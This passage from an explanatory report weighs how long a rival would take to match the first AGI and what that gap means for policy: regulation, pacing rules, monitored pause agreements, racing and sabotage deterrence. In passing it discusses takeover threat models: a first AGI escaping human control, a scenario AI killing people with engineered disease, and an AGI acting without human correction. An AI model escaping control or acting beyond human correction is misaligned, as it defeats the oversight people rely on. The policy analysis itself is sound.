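Gan's model covers a much shorter period, the 18 months after AI automates machine learning engineering, and AGI would come somewhere within it. Gan's equations imply that 12 months would remain if AGI came a tenth of the way up the capability scale, seven months if it came a quarter of the way up, and three months if it came halfway. A follower that stayed six months behind would reach AGI before the period ended only if AGI was in the lowest 29 percent of the scale. Superintelligence might take somewhat longer than this, because it has to be far better than the best experts.

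The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project. According to Gan, the project's model gives medians of nine to 18 months for the same period, with 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The single year in *AI 2027* was at the fast end. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and human research labour, which would make the period longer unless AI made up for it. Cotra's naive extrapolation of METR's result, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, is faster still and gives superintelligence within a year of November 2026. If AGI comes first, less than a year would separate it from superintelligence.

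A shortage of chips could slow the leader down. For illustration, Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. A leader with twice the computing power that AGI required would then have to increase it 50-fold. If its computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, this would take almost three years, however good its algorithms-only research was. No one knows the true requirement, and a smaller one would shorten the wait.

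### Which comes first

The table compares five modelled times from AGI to superintelligence with four replication gaps. In the race model, the gap is four months if the first success makes the others four times as fast, and 15 months if it doesn't speed them up. A follower that keeps a constant lag takes six months, and one that learns nothing from the leader takes about 30 months. The table leaves out Gan's 12-month catch-up time because it applies only if the leader halts, in which case the leader does not build superintelligence.

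| Time from AGI to superintelligence | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 6 months | Gap of 15 months | Gap of 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Gan, AGI halfway up the scale) | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| 5.4 months (Burtsev, strongest feedback) | Second AGI | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| 7 months (Gan, AGI a quarter of the way up) | Second AGI | Second AGI | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
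| 32 months (Burtsev, moderate feedback) | Second AGI | Second AGI | Second AGI | Second AGI |
| 53 months (Burtsev, global competition) | Second AGI | Second AGI | Second AGI | Second AGI |

Several of these results are close, and the race formula gives only average gaps. If the average gap is 15 months and superintelligence arrives after seven months, there is still a 37 percent chance that the second AGI arrives before superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives after 32 months, the chance is 88 percent.

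The rows and columns also depend on each other, because a leader that speeds up changes both the time to the second AGI and the time to superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is 12 points beyond AGI, and the follower starts six points behind with the speeds from Gan's example. If the leader gains one point a month, the second AGI arrives after six months and superintelligence after 12. At two points a month, the second AGI arrives after 4.8 months and superintelligence after six, so the follower's margin shrinks from six months to about five weeks. At three points a month, superintelligence arrives after four months, just before the second AGI. A leader that doubled its pace to two points a month and also halved diffusion would reach superintelligence before the second AGI too, because the second AGI would take 6.8 months.

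## How the estimates are used in policy

A short replication gap is one of the main arguments for regulating AI before anyone builds AGI. The argument has four premises:

- A rival will build a second AGI within months of the first.
- A careless or hostile developer could do enormous harm with an AGI.
- The first developer could neither stop the rival nor protect everyone else from the rival's AGI.
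- Governments need more than a few months to write rules and start enforcing them.

If all four are true, the rules must be in place before the first AGI exists, and a cautious developer cannot protect the world just by building it first.

The premise about governments is the easiest to defend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that democracies legislate slowly, and that companies in a race keep secret the information the public would need for an informed debate. Even the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended without an agreement on international control.

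However, a long gap would not make it safe to delay writing rules. The first AGI could escape human control, or its owner could misuse it, and rules written afterwards would come too late. The length of the gap therefore matters less to the case for early rules than to how many developers the rules must cover at the start and whether a cautious leader could substitute for them.

A long gap gives the leader time for safety work, but also more power over everyone else. How much of each it gets depends on how it uses the time. A leader that spends three years building superintelligence as fast as it can gains a great deal of power but little extra safety. It would gain more safety and less power if it stopped to study its AGI. Outsiders may not be able to tell which the leader is doing.

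Both arguments depend on there being a recognisable first AGI. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) disputes this and predicts that there will be no discrete "AGI moment", and no clear interval between AI that can do expert-level research by itself and the large-scale use of powerful AI agents. If so, a law that takes effect on the day of the first AGI would have no clear starting date. Legislators could instead tie the law to something measurable, such as the amount of computation used in a training run.

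### Whether a first AGI could guard against a second

The most disputed premise is that the first developer could not protect the world. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concludes from its premises about AI goals that humanity dies if sufficiently capable AGI spreads widely. If so, the obvious use for a first AGI would be to prevent other AGIs, which is what Yudkowsky meant by a pivotal act.

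Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that even a powerful and well-behaved AGI would often fail to defend the world against out-of-control ones. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the AGI enough to let it act, and it may lack resources. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The remaining options were extreme, such as forcibly preventing all other AGIs or letting a friendly AGI act without human correction, and he thought people were unlikely to carry them out.

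The law could also hold back a defender, but not an attacker willing to break it. *ai offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an AI that follows its owners' wishes would have to stay within the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. A company with the first AGI could discover a dangerous project abroad and have no legal way to stop it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful about defence. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the *AI 2027* scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. In the scenario's worst ending, the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin suggests that the spread of airborne disease could be cut fourfold by better ventilation, threefold by immediate warnings to infected people, and by a factor of 1.5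 by modest improvements to the immune system, for a combined 18-fold reduction.

Similarly, software developers with a strong AI could find their own bugs before release, and people could use a slightly weaker AI to help them resist a very persuasive one. Buterin does not think such defences need to work perfectly. An AI that is already powerful has much to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail could deter it. But he sets three conditions: the leading AI must not control local security forces, be able to disable every country's defences at once, or dominate what people read and hear.

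Buterin thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets very far ahead. A short gap would therefore help people defend themselves against a leader that has gone wrong, but it would leave less time to prepare for a dangerous second AGI. Preparations such as installing new ventilation in the world's buildings would take years, even if an AGI designed the ventilation in a day.

Software is easier to protect quickly. The organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had about seven months to fix their software before anyone could download a model of similar ability. This supports Buterin's view for cyberattacks, though not for biological weapons.

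In Gan's model, the benefit of a pause by the leader depends heavily on whether the leader's success also ends the danger from the follower. Suppose the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research while the follower races on. If the follower stops being dangerous once the leader reaches the top of the capability scale, for example because of a defensive intervention, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, the chance falls only from 99 to 94 percent. These levels of risk are assumptions, but the contrast would remain with lower ones.

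### Spending the lead on safety

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

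In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding, but still to allow the routine help that AI already gives researchers. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

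The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and that Amodei said the wait could grow over time. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

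The delay to superintelligence could be longer or shorter than the sum of the waits. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that surpasses top experts by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

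Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A single four-month halt is well short of that, but if a rival did not slow down as well, it would still use up about half of a six-month lead, given the lag and catch-up time in Gan's main example.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers this worry by saying that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China. Gan's results are less reassuring. One rule in Gan's model makes the leader's researchers use an AI from some months earlier, much as a waiting period would. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 percent. But with a follower racing, it raises the total risk from 80 to 87 percent, because it slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can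 catch up.

That finding depends on the assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the rule lowers the total risk from 99 to 97 percent. A limit on the share of compute for capability research, combined with more safety research, does better in both cases because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to any government involvement. In September, he argued that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He also said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

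Sacks is right that a company may slow down by itself, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example. But the effect depends on the replication gap. A leader three years ahead could delay the arrival of more dangerous systems by slowing down alone. If the next American company is only weeks behind, a leader that waits 60 days will probably lose its lead without delaying those systems much. Companies that are close together need a common rule so that they can slow down without one of them taking advantage.

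Sacks also objected on 30 November to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. He said that the cost of compliance would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the cutoff. But a cutoff of 10²⁷ would miss some of the most capable models, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators could address much of his objection by exempting small companies whose models do poorly on tests of dangerous abilities.

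### Agreeing to stop

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He names two possible agreements, Plan A and Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

Plan S, a 2025 draft treaty by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It sets out ways to find and monitor existing AI chips. As long as countries complied with such a treaty, there might be no first AGI, and so no replication gap.

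Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project. As Gan describes it, America and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, calls the method behind it "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare. It involves testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might unfold.

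Plan A allows AI as capable as top experts to exist before the pause, so it would mainly delay superintelligence rather than the first AGI. A short gap between the first and second AGI makes the agreement more attractive, because neither country can expect to stay ahead for long. But it also makes the agreement harder to enforce, because a country that cheats needs less time to catch up or pull ahead.

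### Why a pause becomes harder to enforce

Gan uses game theory to work out how long two countries would keep to a pause. Each country can comply or secretly continue. Gan scores every outcome for each country by combining the value of surviving, the value of controlling powerful AI, and the costs.

| Outcome for a country | Score |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
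| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 1.0, although each would prefer that both comply and score 2.5.

Monitoring can change this. If inspectors discover the cheating before the cheat has caught up, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. Let *m* be the average number of discoveries a month and *w* the months available to respond. The chance of discovery in time is then

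1 − e^(−*m* × *w*).

Compared with a race, a country that cheats gains at most 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, and a country that complies gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting away with it falls to 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. So inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of detecting cheating in time, which requires *m* × *w* to be at least 0.383.

Each country loses 27*m* from monitoring, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. This limits *m* to about 0.056 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives 6.9 months, the shortest response time at which both countries would still accept the agreement.

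If the follower cheats, the response time is the time it needs to catch up with the leader. This is 12 months at the start of the pause but shrinks even while both sides comply, because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing although its AI gets no better. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Score for complying, after monitoring costs |
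|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave both countries worse off than a race, so they would not pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, a response time of 3.4 months would be enough and the agreement could last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a country that cheated to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never make an agreement.

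These dates depend on scores that Gan assumed, and no evidence shows how much governments value survival or control. The game also treats a country as having lost once the other passes its frozen level. But in the same model, a leader that ignored the cheating for all 36 months would still reach the top of the capability scale first. If governments cared only about who reaches the top first, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

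Deterring a country from cheating also takes less monitoring than stopping it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing this to 10 percent at the start of the pause would require about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Fear of a race can also weaken the deterrent. If governments believed that a race carried the 80 percent risk of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower would not believe its threat to restart. Safety research during the pause would make restarting less dangerous, and the threat would become believable after about six months. The agreement would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

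The more reliable finding is that growing compute makes a pause harder to enforce. Plan A's pause would last five years, far longer than the agreement in Gan's example, so it would need other safeguards. Halting the growth of compute would keep the catch-up time from shrinking. Requiring both countries to do equal safety research would extend the agreement from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because it would make complying safer and therefore more valuable.

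Gan also considers a follower that has as much compute as the leader and catches up in only 4.4 months. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so the countries could not agree at the original monitoring cost, but could at half that cost. Limits on a follower's chips can therefore support an agreement as well as a race.

### Racing to stay ahead

Supporters of a race generally accept that AGI is dangerous but think that losing to a rival would be worse. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, this view assumes that AGI is possible soon, that it gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who that is, and that rivals are racing or soon will be.

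Some analysts question whether the first country to get AGI could dominate its rivals. Being one step ahead in capability may never be enough. A country might need a much larger lead, such as having AI at level 30 while its rivals were still at level 15. That lead would be hard to build, because rivals could steal or distil the leader's models, or attack its data centres.

A leader whose AI rapidly improved itself might still gain a decisive lead. If superintelligence followed AGI within three months, a rival six months behind might never have time to steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rapid self-improvement also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then nobody wins. This is a good reason to value victory less, but it does not show that a decisive lead is impossible.

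They use simple scores to show how these arguments affect a country's choice.

| Outcome for a country | Score according to supporters of a race | Score after the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

With the revised scores, a country gains nothing from racing if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so any doubt about the rival favours racing. The case for restraint therefore depends on another of their claims, that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Holding back is better only if it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for example from 90 to below 60 percent. They warn against relying on the exact scores, and different scores would change the one-third threshold.

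Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race was under way, citing low government spending on frontier AI, researchers who moved between countries, and the many open-weight models. That evidence is now dated, because they count attempts to slow competitors as part of racing and America has since tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips.

Racing is most useful when the leader's advantage is about as long as the time from AGI to superintelligence, because a few months could then decide whether the leader reaches superintelligence before a rival has AGI. If superintelligence comes a year after AGI, a leader three years ahead has time to slow down, but a leader one month ahead will face a rival AGI for most of that year even if racing gains it another month or two. Nobody knows how long either period will be, so a government could accept the risks of a race and gain little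 from it.

### Sabotaging rivals

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Countries would threaten to disable any project that tried to build superintelligence. They would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and use physical attacks on data centres only as a last resort. If every country expected this, none would try to race ahead.

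A long gap gives a trailing country more reason to attack and more time to do it. A country three years behind may see sabotage as its only way to avoid domination. If it is only three months behind, it can finish its own AGI instead, and it may not have time to find and disable the leader's project. The leader could also sabotage the follower to lengthen the gap.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that such deterrence could slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently. Destroying data centres does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a run that needs 29,000 chips today would need only about 800 after two years, and a rival could hide those much more easily.

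Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that deterrence could lead to war. A country might attack a data centre because it wrongly believed that the centre held a forbidden project. AI could make projects so resistant to cyberattacks that only missiles could stop them. The threat of attack deters only governments that know about it and believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which is more dangerous.

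### Keeping options open

RAND's 2026 strategy for the United States avoids choosing among these approaches for now. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in *Import AI 473* (2026). RAND sets out seven possible strategies, ranging from American dominance and joint development with China to a global moratorium and the destruction of foreign projects. The right choice depends on five unknowns:

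- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist
- whether countries can agree on restraint
- whether one country can gain a decisive advantage
- whether a country can suppress other AI programmes

RAND therefore recommends spending money now on things that several strategies would need, including safety research, better knowledge of who has computing power, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. Clark thinks current American policy puts nearly all its effort into speed, like building a faster car without seat belts or brakes.

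The weakness of this approach is that a government can lose options while it waits for better information. Growing compute, for example, makes an agreement harder to enforce every month. With a gap of three years, a government could watch the first AGI for some months before deciding whether to negotiate, slow down or continue. If the gap were only three months, it would have to decide much of this beforehand, including who could order a pause and on what evidence. RAND's emergency plans would help only if they settled such questions in advance.

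### Policies for a gap of three months or three years

A one-year pause by the leader alone makes sense if the gap is three years but not if it is three months. Relying on the first AGI to defend the world also requires a long gap. Even a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of a three-month lead over a rival that did not wait, but only a small part of a three-year lead.

Outside testing and risk assessments before the first AGI make sense in either case, because the first system may be dangerous whether or not a second follows. Governments can also start on defences that take a long time to build, such as cleaner air in buildings and better detection of new diseases, which would be worth having even if AGI never arrived.

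Protecting weights and methods is also useful, because it could lengthen a gap that leaks would otherwise keep short, and it keeps a single theft from ending a long one. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds about three months to the catch-up time. If the leader spends that extra time on safety research, the risk of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

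Security also leaves more power with the leader, which Buterin considers dangerous in itself. Stronger security therefore makes independent oversight of the leader more important. The leader could still share safety methods while securing the rest of its work. In the version of Gan's model in which the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. Some safety methods also make AI more capable, so the leader would have to choose which ones to share.

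Governments can develop cheaper ways to verify an agreement before they decide whether to sign one. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds more than a year to the agreement, and for rivals with equal compute it determines whether they can agree at all.

A duty to report new capabilities to the government promptly would matter most if the gap between the first and second AGI is short. Metaculus forecasters expected the first AGI to stay secret for about 47 days, which would be about half of a three-month gap. The same delay would be a small part of a three-year gap, but the government would still want to know that one company had an AGI and what it was doing with it.
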